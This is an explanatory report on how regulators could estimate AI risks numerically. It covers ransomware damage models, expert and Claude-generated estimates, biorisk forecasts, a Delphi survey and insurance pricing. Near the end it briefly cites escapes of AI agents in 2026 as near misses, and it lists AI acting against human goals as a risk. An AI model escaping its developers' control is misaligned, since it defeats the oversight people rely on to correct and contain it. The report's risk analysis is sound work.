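For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that the logarithm of each quantity follows a bell curve. If *h* is half the logarithm of high divided by low, the four values of *h* combine as

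*h* for the total = √(*h*₁² + *h*₂² + *h*₃² + *h*₄²)

The middle estimate is $61 million a year, with a 90% range from $4 million to about $920 million. If all four quantities were at their low ends, the damage would be $375,000, and if all were at their high ends, it would be $10 billion. The 90% range is narrower than this because some errors cancel out.

Suppose a regulator had set a limit of $500 million a year. The middle estimate and the average, about $240 million, are both below that limit, but the top of the range is above it. The activity would therefore fail if the regulator required 95% confidence that the limit would be met.

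Almost half of the uncertainty comes from the number of gangs. The researchers started with 700 criminal groups and individuals who rent ransomware from larger gangs. They assumed that about 200 were gangs of the right size, that 40% of those attacked companies of this size, that 40% of those both locked and stole data, and that 29% of those broke in through software flaws, which left about ten. A regulator with police intelligence could probably improve some of these assumptions.

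The relative effect of AI on risk may be easier to estimate than the total risk. If AI led to 1.5 times as many gangs, 1.3 times as many attempts per gang, 1.4 times the chance of success and 1.2 times the damage per successful attempt, the risk would be about 3.3 times as high. That ratio would be the same whether there were originally five gangs or 20.

### What the cyberattack study found

The nine scenarios ranged from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts worked only on the ransomware scenario, which required about 50 estimates from each. They answered separately, discussed their reasons, then answered again. For the other eight scenarios, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered as five invented experts, such as a malware analyst, and one human expert checked its answers for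 implausible figures.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available in October 2025 increased the expected damage. The increase was largest for email fraud, partly because AI can write personalised messages. The estimates were higher still for a future AI that could complete every task in the study's two hacking tests. In some scenarios most of the increase came from more attackers, and in others from a higher chance of success or more damage per attack.

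Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude's invented experts argued that current AI tools might hinder skilled hackers. They also tended to give narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which removed some of the highest values and lowered the average. The fall may therefore reflect how Claude makes estimates more than it reflects the danger from AI.

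The researchers could compare Claude's estimates with those of human experts on the ransomware scenario. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the experts' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk could be more than ten times as high as Claude's.

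The human experts also made odd estimates. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. An expert who disagrees with everyone else should usually be less certain, but the correlation between disagreement and uncertainty averaged only 0.38.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They assumed that attackers could get past an AI model's safeguards and that defenders would not improve, which probably makes the estimates too high. They also left out entirely new kinds of attack, which makes the estimates too low.

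The results are also hard to compare with a limit on catastrophes because they describe average yearly damage. A 5% chance that the average is above $1 billion is different from a 5% chance of a single billion-dollar attack, because the average could come from thousands of small thefts. The researchers acknowledge that rare, extreme attacks probably need separate modelling.

### Forecasts of human-caused epidemics

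In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people. The estimates were for 2028, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert's answers are below, with the chance over ten years if the yearly risk stayed the same.

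| Situation | Yearly chance | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI has several dangerous abilities | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI has those abilities, but safeguards are in place | 0.4% | 4% |

One of the abilities was matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The safeguards were protections on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. The experts expected the two together to remove more than 90% of the added risk. An AI regulator with no power over companies that sell DNA could not count on the full reduction.

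These estimates are rough, but they may be good enough for some comparisons. If HSE's criterion for industrial accidents fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for 100,000 deaths would be 1 in 10 million a year. The experts estimate that AI would add 0.1 percentage points to the risk even with safeguards. That is 1 in 1,000, or 10,000 times the limit, so the added risk would still be too high if they had overestimated it a thousandfold. More precise estimates would matter if the regulator chose a much looser limit, such as 1 in 500.

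### What 272 experts expected by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi survey of 272 AI experts from 37 countries, who could revise their answers over three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once assuming no new measures against AI risks, and again assuming that governments and organisations took practical, cost-effective ones.

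| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI acting against human goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

With no new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic. Even with practical measures, every risk had at least a 5% chance. The risks overlap, so adding up their probabilities would count some disasters more than once.

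"Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, a worldwide collapse of democracy, or several other kinds of equally severe harm. If a regulator values preventing a death at $10 million, a million deaths equal a loss of $10 trillion, 100 times the financial threshold. One expert might have been thinking of an expensive cyberattack and another of a pandemic.

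Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. This is clearly right for a catastrophe that kills a million people, since the chance is about 2% a year. It is less clear for a $100 billion loss, because safety regulators such as HSE and the NRC have mainly set limits on deaths.

The experts disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe was. For dangerous capabilities, their average estimate was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%, but that interval measures only the uncertainty in the average. About 120 participants said they had expertise in that field. If most of them answered, an interval that wide implies that individual answers typically differed from the average by around 25 percentage points, so many must have been close to zero and some well above 50%.

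The choice of experts may also have raised the estimates. People who worry about AI are probably more likely to volunteer for such a survey, and each expert rated only the risks they knew about. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a good record do. They cite forecasting tournaments that estimated a 0.01% to 0.35% chance by 2030, but of a far larger disaster that kills at least 800 million people.

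### Checking the estimates

As with reactor accidents and banking crises, estimating the risk by waiting to see how often such events happen would take far too long. Even if the true chance of a large human-caused epidemic were 1.5% a year, five times the experts' baseline, there would be an 86% chance of having none in ten years.

Researchers can check forecasts of AI progress much sooner. In the epidemic study, the median participant expected AI to match the virologists' test performance only after 2030, but when the researchers ran the test, they found that AI models already did. This error doesn't prove that the participants were also wrong about epidemics, but a regulator should not assume it has until 2030 to prepare.

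Another check is whether separate teams reach similar answers. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1%. It assumes that AI helps an extra 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps with planning an attack. The increase is nearly sevenfold, compared with fivefold in the forecasting study. But the two studies appear to share an author, and they define the danger differently. *Dual Use AI Capabilities* puts the added harm at 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

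Cybercrime happens often enough to provide better data. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and none appears, analysts can look for the mistake. But other changes can hide the effect of AI. Police disrupted the ransomware group LockBit in February 2024, and the average payment to criminals using its software fell from about $30,000 that year to $5,000 in 2025. Victims also hide attacks, and criminals rarely publish their failures, so the chance of success is particularly hard to measure.

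Near misses, such as the escapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents in the summer of 2026, can quickly show that a low estimate is wrong. Suppose one assessor had put the yearly chance of such an escape at 1 in 100 per developer, and another at 1 in 4. If escapes at different companies are independent, the chance that at least two of ten similar developers have one in the same year is about 1 in 230 on the first estimate and 3 in 4 on the second. The incidents would then be strong evidence for the second estimate.

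The same incidents are much weaker evidence of how often an escape would kill someone. A regulator would also need to know how many tests the companies had run and how many escapes they had stopped. In late 2025, Murray and colleagues judged that there were too few AI incident reports for reliable statistics. Mandatory reporting under state laws should help if companies report minor escapes as well as harmful ones.

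### Whether the numbers mean anything

Critics can argue that such estimates are only opinions stated as precise numbers. Nobody has observed enough AI catastrophes to know how often they happen, and a model leaves out any route to disaster that its builders did not imagine. Its ranges may therefore be too narrow even if every expert answers carefully. A company could also choose experts and scenarios that produce a low estimate of total risk.

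Murray and colleagues reply that publishing numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree. In the ransomware study, some experts thought an AI that was good at hacking would also be better at negotiating ransoms. Others thought these skills had become less closely linked as developers trained models more heavily on technical tasks. A regulator could test this by comparing negotiations with and without AI, but wouldn't have known what to test if both groups had only called the risk "high".

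The team also thinks the results can help rank risks, but this is only partly convincing. The Delphi study gives good reason to prioritize dangerous capabilities over a risk with a 5% chance of catastrophe, but its top two risks differ by half a percentage point and their intervals overlap almost completely. Rankings can also be wrong if the errors vary between risks. Claude underestimated quantities more than probabilities, so it might give too low a rank to an attack that depends on large numbers of criminals.

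Touzet and colleagues studied five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that each relied on probabilities but also required firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. Developers cannot yet offer such guarantees for AI models because they do not understand well enough how the models work. A regulator could still use simpler rules alongside probability estimates, such as a ban on releasing a model whose developer has not tested its emergency shutdown.

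### Pricing an AI disaster

Insurers already estimate the cost of disasters that have not happened. The US government shares their losses from major terrorist attacks and has for years required them to estimate the cost of hypothetical attacks. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes making similar estimates for the most severe AI risks.

For example, the Treasury could describe an AI-assisted attack that shut down three banks' payment systems for five days and ask every insurer what it would have to pay. If two insurers with similar customers gave answers that differed tenfold, officials could find out why. One insurer might have assumed that the banks had working backups, or that its policies excluded cyberattacks. The exercise would improve the damage figures in AI risk models, which now depend heavily on expert guesses.

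It would not show how likely the attack was, but the Treasury could learn something about that by also asking what insurers would charge to cover the loss. An insurer willing to cover a $1 billion loss for $2 million a year probably thinks the chance of that loss in a given year is below 1 in 500, since the premium must also pay for its costs and profit. But insurers have little experience of AI disasters, and they would charge less if they expected the government to cover part of the loss. Prices are also of little use for the very worst outcomes, because no insurer could pay claims after a disaster that destroyed the economy.
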